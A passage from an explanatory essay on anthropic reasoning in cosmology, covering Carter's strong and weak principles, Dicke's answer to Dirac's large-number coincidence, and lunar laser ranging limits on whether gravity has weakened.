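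This derivation also depends on the amount of matter relative to radiation, measured as the number of protons and neutrons per unit volume divided by the cube of the radiation's temperature. If this ratio were far larger, the universe would have expanded much further since galaxies began to grow, and curvature could have come to dominate its expansion. In Planck units the ratio is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, close to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, the square root of the proton's mass. Carter found this agreement "much more striking and fundamental" than the one he was deriving, but he did not explain it.

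In 2007 Carter gave a simpler route to the proton count. Gravity acts on matter of density ρ over a time of about 1/√(Gρ), so a universe of age t should have a density of about 1/Gt². The mass within the distance that light can travel in that time is roughly ρ(ct)³, or c³t/G. Dividing by the mass of a proton gives

N ≈ c³t/GM.

This gives 1 × 10⁸⁰ protons for the present age and exactly α⁻² for the lifetime in Dicke's formula. The proton count thus follows from the age of the universe, which Dicke had already explained. But the first step of this simpler route assumes that curvature is unimportant, which Carter had tried to derive in 1974. If negative curvature dominated, the density would be far below 1/Gt².

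### Why the strong principle needs other universes

Carter held that a prediction from the weak principle "can amount to a complete physical explanation", but that one from the strong principle cannot, however rigorous it is. The weak principle selects from times and places that really exist, such as the range of dates in Dicke's argument. If there is only one universe, there is no such range of constants to select from. For example, we can infer from our existence that space is not strongly curved, but this does not explain why.

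To turn such inferences into explanations, Carter suggested "as a last resort" a world ensemble, a collection of universes with all conceivable combinations of constants and initial conditions. Observers could exist only in some of these universes, which he called the cognizable subset. If every universe in the subset has a certain feature, all observers will find it. If only most have it, the explanation also requires a probability measure, a rule for how much weight to give each universe. Kragh attaches the ensemble to the weak principle, but Carter's paper introduces it only for the strong one. Carr notes that the two principles merge if the ensemble exists, because our universe is then just our location among many.

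Carter used the ensemble to address why gravity is so weak, a question Dicke had not answered satisfactorily. Dirac had raised the same difficulty at a meeting in Trieste in 1972. Bettini records that when Wheeler mentioned Carter's approach there, Dirac objected that "you have to explain this very big number".

Carter's suggestion started from a result in the 1967 preprint. In small stars energy gets out mainly by convection, the churning of hot gas, and in large stars mainly as radiation. Both kinds exist only because the square root of the gravitational coupling constant α, 7.7 × 10⁻²⁰, happens to be close to the ninth power of the fine-structure constant, 5.9 × 10⁻²⁰. The fine-structure constant, about 1/137, measures the strength of electric forces. If gravity were rather stronger, energy would get out of all main-sequence stars mainly as radiation.

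Carter guessed that planets may form only around stars that have been through a strongly convective phase. Stronger gravity would then mean no planets and, presumably, no observers. If the probability measure also favours constants fairly close to one, most observers should find gravity about as strong as it can be while still letting planets form, which is roughly what we find. Carter called the idea about planets highly speculative. In 2007 he proposed a different reason for gravity's weakness, that weak gravity allows the large planets needed for large brains.

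A deeper theory may also replace explanations of this kind. In 1974 Carter mentioned a possible theory, based on Mach's principle, that would require space to be flat. The leading candidate today is inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe, which would have flattened space whether or not observers later appeared. In *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026), 51 per cent of respondents chose inflation as the best explanation of the universe's flatness and uniformity. In *Anthropic principle in cosmology* (2004), Carter accepted that the strong principle would be unnecessary if a fundamental theory fixed all the constants. But in 1974 he had argued that if such theories kept failing while physicists kept finding strict anthropic limits, they should take the ensemble seriously, "even if one did not like it".

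### Objections to the strong principle

The most obvious difficulty is that we cannot observe other universes. Ellis considers their existence basically untestable and warns that physicists can use an ensemble to explain almost anything. Versions based on string theory postulate perhaps 10⁵⁰⁰ universes to explain ours.

Defenders answer that anthropic reasoning has made successful predictions, and their best example is the cosmological constant. Simple calculations from quantum theory give a value many powers of ten larger than astronomers observe, and a value that large would have prevented galaxies from forming. In 1998 the physicist Steven Weinberg and two colleagues argued that typical observers should find a value not far below the largest that allows galaxies to form. If the constant contributed much less than 0.6 of the critical density, the density at which space is flat, anthropic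 reasoning could not explain why it was so small. Measurements then gave about 0.7. Ellis accepts this as legitimate evidence for an ensemble of universes, but points out that no value of the constant could have disproved one.

Another common example is weaker. In the early 1950s the astronomer Fred Hoyle predicted an energy level in the carbon nucleus, because stars could not otherwise make as much carbon as there is, and experiments confirmed it. But Hoyle reasoned from the abundance of carbon and, according to Ellis, seems to have connected the prediction to life only later. The prediction did not require other universes either.

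There is also no agreed probability measure. Ellis cites work by Roberto Trotta and Glenn Starkman, who weighted universes by the number of observations their inhabitants could make. They concluded that anthropic reasoning cannot explain the cosmological constant unless there is a fundamental reason to prefer one weighting to another. Carter anticipated the problem in the 1970 notes that Bettini quotes. He wrote that the choice of measure "presents a deep problem", but that one could largely avoid it by looking for features common to every universe with observers. This is a good reply for strict limits, but it does not help with the cosmological constant or Carter's own account of weak gravity, because those arguments concern what most observers would find.

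Carter himself became less confident in the strong principle. In 1983 he wrote that he would not defend it with the same conviction as the weak one, partly because nobody knows what forms of life other values of the constants might allow. At a conference in Venice in 1988 he suggested that if the fine-structure constant had been different, other processes might have served the same functions.

Physicists still disagree about what explains the constants. Afshordi and colleagues asked 1,675 people in an open online poll in 2025. The most popular answer, chosen by 26 per cent, was that the constants are brute facts that need no further explanation. Another 20 per cent chose selection in a multiverse, the modern term for an ensemble of universes, 16 per cent chose a principle that sets the constants' values, and 9 per cent chose an intelligent designer. The respondents selected themselves, so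 these figures may not represent physicists in general. But in *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics*, Chen, Halper and Afshordi (2025) reported the same top two answers from a 2024 conference, where 33 per cent of 79 respondents chose brute facts and 24 per cent chose the multiverse.

The larger poll also supports a connection that Carter made in 1974. He argued that the ensemble goes little further than the physicist Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe has many equally real branches. Eighty-seven respondents chose both the multiverse and the "many worlds" interpretation, while only about 36 would be expected to if the two answers were unrelated.

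These objections do not apply to Dicke's argument, which compares different times in the one universe we observe. It doesn't require unobservable worlds or a measure over possible constants. It also holds if some forms of life can do without stars. That possibility does threaten the strong principle, because such life might flourish under very different constants. But as Carter replied in 1983, we know that we depend on a star and a planet, and we must take this into account when we work out what we should expect to see. Even if most observers in the universe live in some other way, Dicke's limits on the date still apply to observers like us.

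## Whether gravity has weakened, and what a selection effect explains

Dirac's law predicts a rate of change in G that astronomers can check. If G falls as 1/t and the universe is 13.8 billion years old, G now decreases by 7.2 parts in 10¹¹ per year. In Dirac's 1938 model, the rate is three times the Hubble rate, or about 2 parts in 10¹⁰ per year. Dicke's argument does not predict whether G changes, because observers living while stars shine would find the large numbers roughly equal whether G is constant or changes slowly. His argument depends on the claim that observers should not treat the present as a random moment.

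### An overheated Earth

In 1948 the physicist Edward Teller argued that stronger gravity in the past would have made the Earth too hot for life. *The fundamental constants and their variation* gives the steps. Stronger gravity makes the Sun's core hotter, and for a Sun of mass S the luminosity L varies as G⁷S⁵. It also pulls the Earth closer. If the Earth keeps its angular momentum, the radius r of its orbit varies as 1/(GS). The sunlight reaching the Earth varies as L/r², and the Earth's temperature T as the fourth root of that:

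T ∝ (L/r²)^(1/4) ∝ G^(9/4) S^(7/4).

Teller took the universe to be about 2 billion years old. If so, under Dirac's law gravity would have been 11 per cent stronger 200 million years ago, enough to raise the Earth's average temperature from 15 °C to 92 °C. Fossils show plenty of life at that time, so Teller concluded that Dirac was probably wrong.

Gamow noted in 1967 that the objection's weak point was the age of the universe. With an age of 13.8 billion years, the same formula gives a harmless 25 °C for 200 million years ago. But it still gives the boiling point of water for 1.5 billion years ago and 227 °C for 3 billion years ago, when algae were already alive.

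Dirac tried to avoid this conclusion in letters to Gamow that year. According to *Varying Alpha* (2009), he suggested that the Sun picks up matter as it travels around the galaxy, so it was lighter and dimmer in the past. By Teller's formula, the Sun would have had to gain about 27 per cent of its present mass in the last 3 billion years to keep the Earth's temperature steady. *Varying Alpha* calls the proposal highly improbable and points out that it is itself an anthropic argument. Dirac assumed that we live beside a star with an unusual history because otherwise we would not be here.

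More seriously, Teller's formula leaves out the atmosphere. Kragh reports that Dirk ter Haar objected in 1950 that a hotter Earth would be covered in cloud, which reflects sunlight. Dicke recalculated the temperature for the much slower weakening in his own theory, allowed for water vapour, and found no conflict with early life. He also noted that ordinary stellar physics makes the young Sun fainter. According to Peebles, Dicke used an estimate that the Sun has brightened by a factor of 1.6 since it formed. That helps Dirac only a little, since even the whole factor would lower the calculated temperature for 3 billion years ago from 227 °C to about 170 °C. Giudice (2008), in *Naturally Speaking*, still presents the boiling oceans as a refutation of Dirac, but the uncertainty about clouds makes them at most a strong reason to doubt him. Dicke eventually gave up on such tests because he found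 it "too hard to try to get fundamental physics out of the earth".

The Sun's age gives another argument, which does not depend on clouds. The Sun would have burned its fuel faster if gravity had been stronger in the past. In 1964 Pochoda and Schwarzschild calculated that if G varied as 1/t, the Sun should already have become a red giant unless the universe was at least 15 billion years old. The universe is now estimated to be slightly younger than that. But this argument, like Teller's, assumes that the Sun's mass has stayed the same.

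### Timing the Moon

A direct test became possible in 1969, when the crew of Apollo 11 left a reflector on the Moon. Two later Apollo crews and two Soviet rovers added four more. An observatory fires short laser pulses at a reflector and calculates its distance from the round-trip time and the speed of light. On average less than one photon returns from each pulse, so analysts combine 5 to 15 minutes of measurements into one data point.

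A change in G would show up in the Moon's orbit. Trivedi (2025), in *Future Dark Energy Constraints from Atomic Clocks*, derives the effect from Kepler's law, n²a³ = G × mass, where a is the size of the orbit and n is the Moon's angular speed. If angular momentum stays the same, then

a′/a = −G′/G and n′/n = 2G′/G,

where a prime marks a rate of change. As gravity weakens, the orbit widens and the Moon slows down. At Dirac's rate the orbit would grow by 2.8 centimetres a year. The loss of speed is easier to detect because its effect on the Moon's position grows as the square of the time. After fifty years the Moon would be almost 6 kilometres behind where it would be if G were constant.

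Tides complicate the measurement because they also push the Moon outwards, by about 3.8 centimetres a year. With enough accurate data, analysts can separate the two effects, because they slow the Moon by different amounts for the same widening of its orbit. When the orbit widens by one part in a billion, the Moon's angular speed falls by 1.5 parts in a billion if tides are the cause and by 2 parts in a billion if weakening gravity is.

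Biskupek, Müller and Torre (2020), in *Benefit of New High-Precision LLR Data for the Determination of Relativistic Parameters*, used 27,485 data points from April 1970 to April 2020. They fitted a model of the Earth, Moon and planets with constant G, then repeated the fit with a steady change in G as an additional unknown. The typical mismatch between measured and calculated distances fell from more than 25 centimetres in 1970 to about 2 centimetres after 2006. They found G′/G to be (−5.0 ± 9.6) × 10⁻¹⁵ a year, which is consistent with no change. The uncertainty is about 7,500 times smaller than Dirac's predicted rate.

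The result depends on some choices in the analysis. A changing G and the rotation of the Moon's core have similar effects, so Biskupek and colleagues held the core's rotation at its value from the first fit. When they also allowed the rate of change of G to vary with time, the result was (0.2 ± 1.3) × 10⁻¹⁴. Neither choice affects the conclusion about Dirac's law, which would fail even if the true uncertainty were a hundred times larger.

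The table compares the predictions with measurements from orbits. *Fundamental constants* (2024) reports the 1991 limit, and Biskupek and colleagues cite the limit from MESSENGER, a spacecraft that orbited Mercury.

| Prediction or measurement | G′/G per year |
|---|---|
| Dirac's 1938 model | −2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| G falling as 1/t, age 13.8 billion years | −7.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Brans–Dicke theory with w = 6 | −6.6 × 10⁻¹² |
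| Lunar ranging, 1991 | at most 1.04 × 10⁻¹¹ in size |
| Orbit of Mercury (MESSENGER), 2018 | less than 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Lunar ranging, 2018 | (7.1 ± 7.6) × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Lunar ranging, 2020 | (−5.0 ± 9.6) × 10⁻¹⁵ |

By 1991 the lunar data had ruled out gravity weakening at Dirac's rate. They have since ruled out the slower rate that Dicke favoured, which is almost 700 times the uncertainty in the latest measurement. This does not undermine Dicke's explanation of the coincidence.

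More recent papers report even smaller limits from the spectra of distant objects. Le (2024), in *Exploring secular variation of the gravitational constant from high-resolution quasar spectra*, gives (0.9 ± 2.8) × 10⁻¹⁵ a year. *Probing Variations of Newton's Constant in Strong Gravitational Fields* (2026) gives (−0.014 ± 0.016) × 10⁻¹⁵ from white dwarfs, the dense remnants of stars like the Sun. Spectral lines mainly reveal changes in atomic constants, such as the fine-structure constant, so deriving a limit on G from them requires a theory that links G to those constants. Dirac's theory keeps the atomic constants fixed while G falls, so these spectra do not test it.

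Direct tests of whether gravity is weakening should also improve. Molli, Fienga and colleagues (2026), in *NovaMoon*, describe a planned station near the Moon's south pole with a new reflector and atomic clocks. They expect its measurements to be sensitive to possible changes in fundamental constants. Turyshev (2025), in *Solar System Experiments in the Search for Dark Energy and Dark Matter*, expects ranging accurate to less than a millimetre to reach a sensitivity of 3 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

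### Do two metrics save Dirac's theory?

Dirac's later theories need separate treatment because they do not use the ordinary equations for an orbit under changing gravity. Lunar ranging compares the Moon's motion, which is a gravitational clock, with atomic clocks on Earth. In Dirac's theories the two kinds of clock drift apart, so measured orbits grow if matter creation is multiplicative, as they usually would under a falling G, but shrink if it is additive.

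The published limit on G therefore does not apply directly to these theories, but the orbital changes they predict would still be easy to detect. In both, the size and period of an orbit each change by 7 parts in 10¹¹ a year. After fifty years the Moon would be about 3 kilometres ahead of or behind its expected position. The Earth's distance from the Sun, which tides leave almost unchanged, would change by 11 metres a year, and the tracking of planets and spacecraft would clearly show a drift of that size in either direction.

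There is one loophole. Orbits depend on G multiplied by mass, so ranging would detect nothing if G fell as 1/t while every mass grew in proportion to t. Dirac could not use this loophole without giving up the large numbers hypothesis, which led him to a changing G and requires the number of particles to grow as t².

### Random times and random observers

In 2007 Carter named Dirac's assumption that we live at a random time the "ubiquity principle". He proposed instead that, before looking at the evidence, we should weight each place and time by the number of observers comparable to ourselves that it contains. A time without observers then gets no weight, however long it lasts. Giudice makes the same point using the monasteries of Mount Athos in Greece. There are about a million times more Chinese people than inhabitants of Mount Athos, but a visitor there should still expect to meet a monk.

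Nobody knows the true range of possible ages of the universe, but suppose for illustration that its age at a random moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in a span of 100 powers of ten. Suppose also that two numbers match if they are within two powers of ten of each other. The chance of a match is then 4 per cent if G is constant, whereas Dirac's law makes a match almost certain at any time.

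Suppose that observers can live only between the deaths of the first massive stars, after about 3 million years, and those of the last red dwarfs, after about 10¹³ years, a span of 6.5 powers of ten. Dirac's force ratio corresponds to an age of about 700 million years, so a match means an age between 7 million and 70 billion years, which is four powers of ten. If the age is equally likely to fall in any power of ten within the span, the chance of a match is 4/6.5, or about 60 per cent.

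Before Dicke, the coincidence seemed to have a 4 per cent probability of arising by chance and to be nearly certain under Dirac's law, so it favoured Dirac's law by about 25 to 1. Dicke's argument reduces that advantage to less than 2 to 1, which is too little to justify a new law of gravity. Choosing between the two explanations therefore depends on measurements of G.

Measurements of whether G has changed do not decide between Dicke's explanation and pure chance, because G can be constant under either. But chance is not really a competing theory, since the 4 per cent figure assumes that someone could be present to compare the numbers at any age of the universe, and we know that observers like us can exist only at some ages.

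The 60 per cent figure depends heavily on giving each power of ten equal weight. If every year up to 10¹³ counts equally, almost all the weight falls in the distant future and the chance of a match drops to 0.7 per cent. If observers are spread evenly over only the first 100 billion years, it rises to about 70 per cent. Carter's rule would settle the matter if we knew how many observers there are at each time, but we do not, especially for planets around red dwarfs.

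Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, offer a more careful way to handle the weighting. For an observer, Alice, they multiply the probability that someone with exactly her memories exists by the probability of picking her at random from all observers. Suppose Alice comes from Wales and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. A larger Welsh population makes it more likely that someone like her exists, while a larger total population makes it less likely that she is picked. The product is proportional to the Welsh share of the total. If Alice starts by treating every possible share as equally likely, her birthplace raises the probability that Wales is the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4. Wales is in fact smaller, but her conclusion is not unreasonable for a sample of one.

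They apply the same method to our star and our date. Let N_G be the number of observers who ever live around stars like the Sun, N_M the number around red dwarfs, and f_G(t) the fraction of the first group living at age t, per unit of time. The probability of our evidence is proportional to

[N_G / (N_G + N_M)] × f_G(13.8 billion years).

This helps Dicke, because red dwarfs appear only in the first factor. Given that we orbit a star like the Sun, our date depends on when such stars have observers. Since these stars last about 10 billion years and become rarer as the gas for new ones runs out, a date within the first 100 billion years is unsurprising. Red dwarfs instead raise the question of why we do not orbit one. Brewer and colleagues conclude that our position is evidence against a universe in which red dwarfs have the large majority of observers. But the evidence is modest, and life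 around red dwarfs could still be as common in total as life around Sun-like stars and lie mostly in the future.

The rules are still in dispute. The statistician Radford Neal prefers to skip picking an observer at random and ask only whether someone with Alice's memories exists. Brewer and colleagues reject this because it makes a person's mere existence strong evidence that life is abundant. They also argue that it does not matter exactly who counts as an observer, provided the group is large enough for the question. Their argument is persuasive in their examples, but they leave a formal theory for later work.

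### Is selection a real explanation?

Dicke's explanation is more than a tautology, although critics often call anthropic reasoning one. They object that it is trivially true that observers find themselves where observers can exist, and that a trivial truth cannot explain anything. The stronger reply is that Dicke also uses the facts that stars make carbon and that their lifetimes are inversely proportional to G. If stars could shine for 10³⁰ years, the trivial premise would be just as true, but it would give no reason to expect a match. Carter replied instead that Dirac's persistent refusal to accept the result shows that the principle has some content, which is not very convincing, since people can also fail to see what follows from a tautology. Lewis and Barnes compare the argument to allowing for the limits of an instrument, which is ordinary scientific practice.

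In *The Thermodynamical Arrow of Time*, Ćirković clarifies the logic with an idea from the philosopher Huw Price. Every explanation takes some things as given and asks why, in view of them, one thing happened rather than another. Dicke took the existence of observers as given, which Dirac had not done. Dicke therefore explains why observers see two similar numbers, but not why observers exist.

Another complaint is that Dicke explained the coincidence only after it was known, though Dirac did too. An explanation should be judged by whether there are independent reasons to believe it, and the physics of stars has plenty of support unrelated to large numbers. Still, the complaint has some force. Dicke's range of dates is so wide that many other ages would also have fit, and his argument led to no new measurement comparable to the search for a changing G. Ćirković calls Dirac's approach "rather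 sterile" compared with Dicke's. That seems unfair to a hypothesis that gave astronomers a specific effect to look for, even though they did not find it.

Some physicists object to any reasoning about observers other than ourselves, arguing that we know our own date and that what hypothetical observers might see at other dates is irrelevant. Carter calls this the "autocentric principle" and considers it logically consistent but useless for making predictions. It would not support Dirac's argument either, because to call the match between the two numbers surprising, he had to compare the present with other times at which someone might have measured them. Without that comparison there is no coincidence to explain and no argument for weakening gravity. Brewer and colleagues add that statistics always involves considering data that one might have had but did not. In most experiments those alternatives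 are purely hypothetical, but here many are real because other people were born in other places and live at other times.
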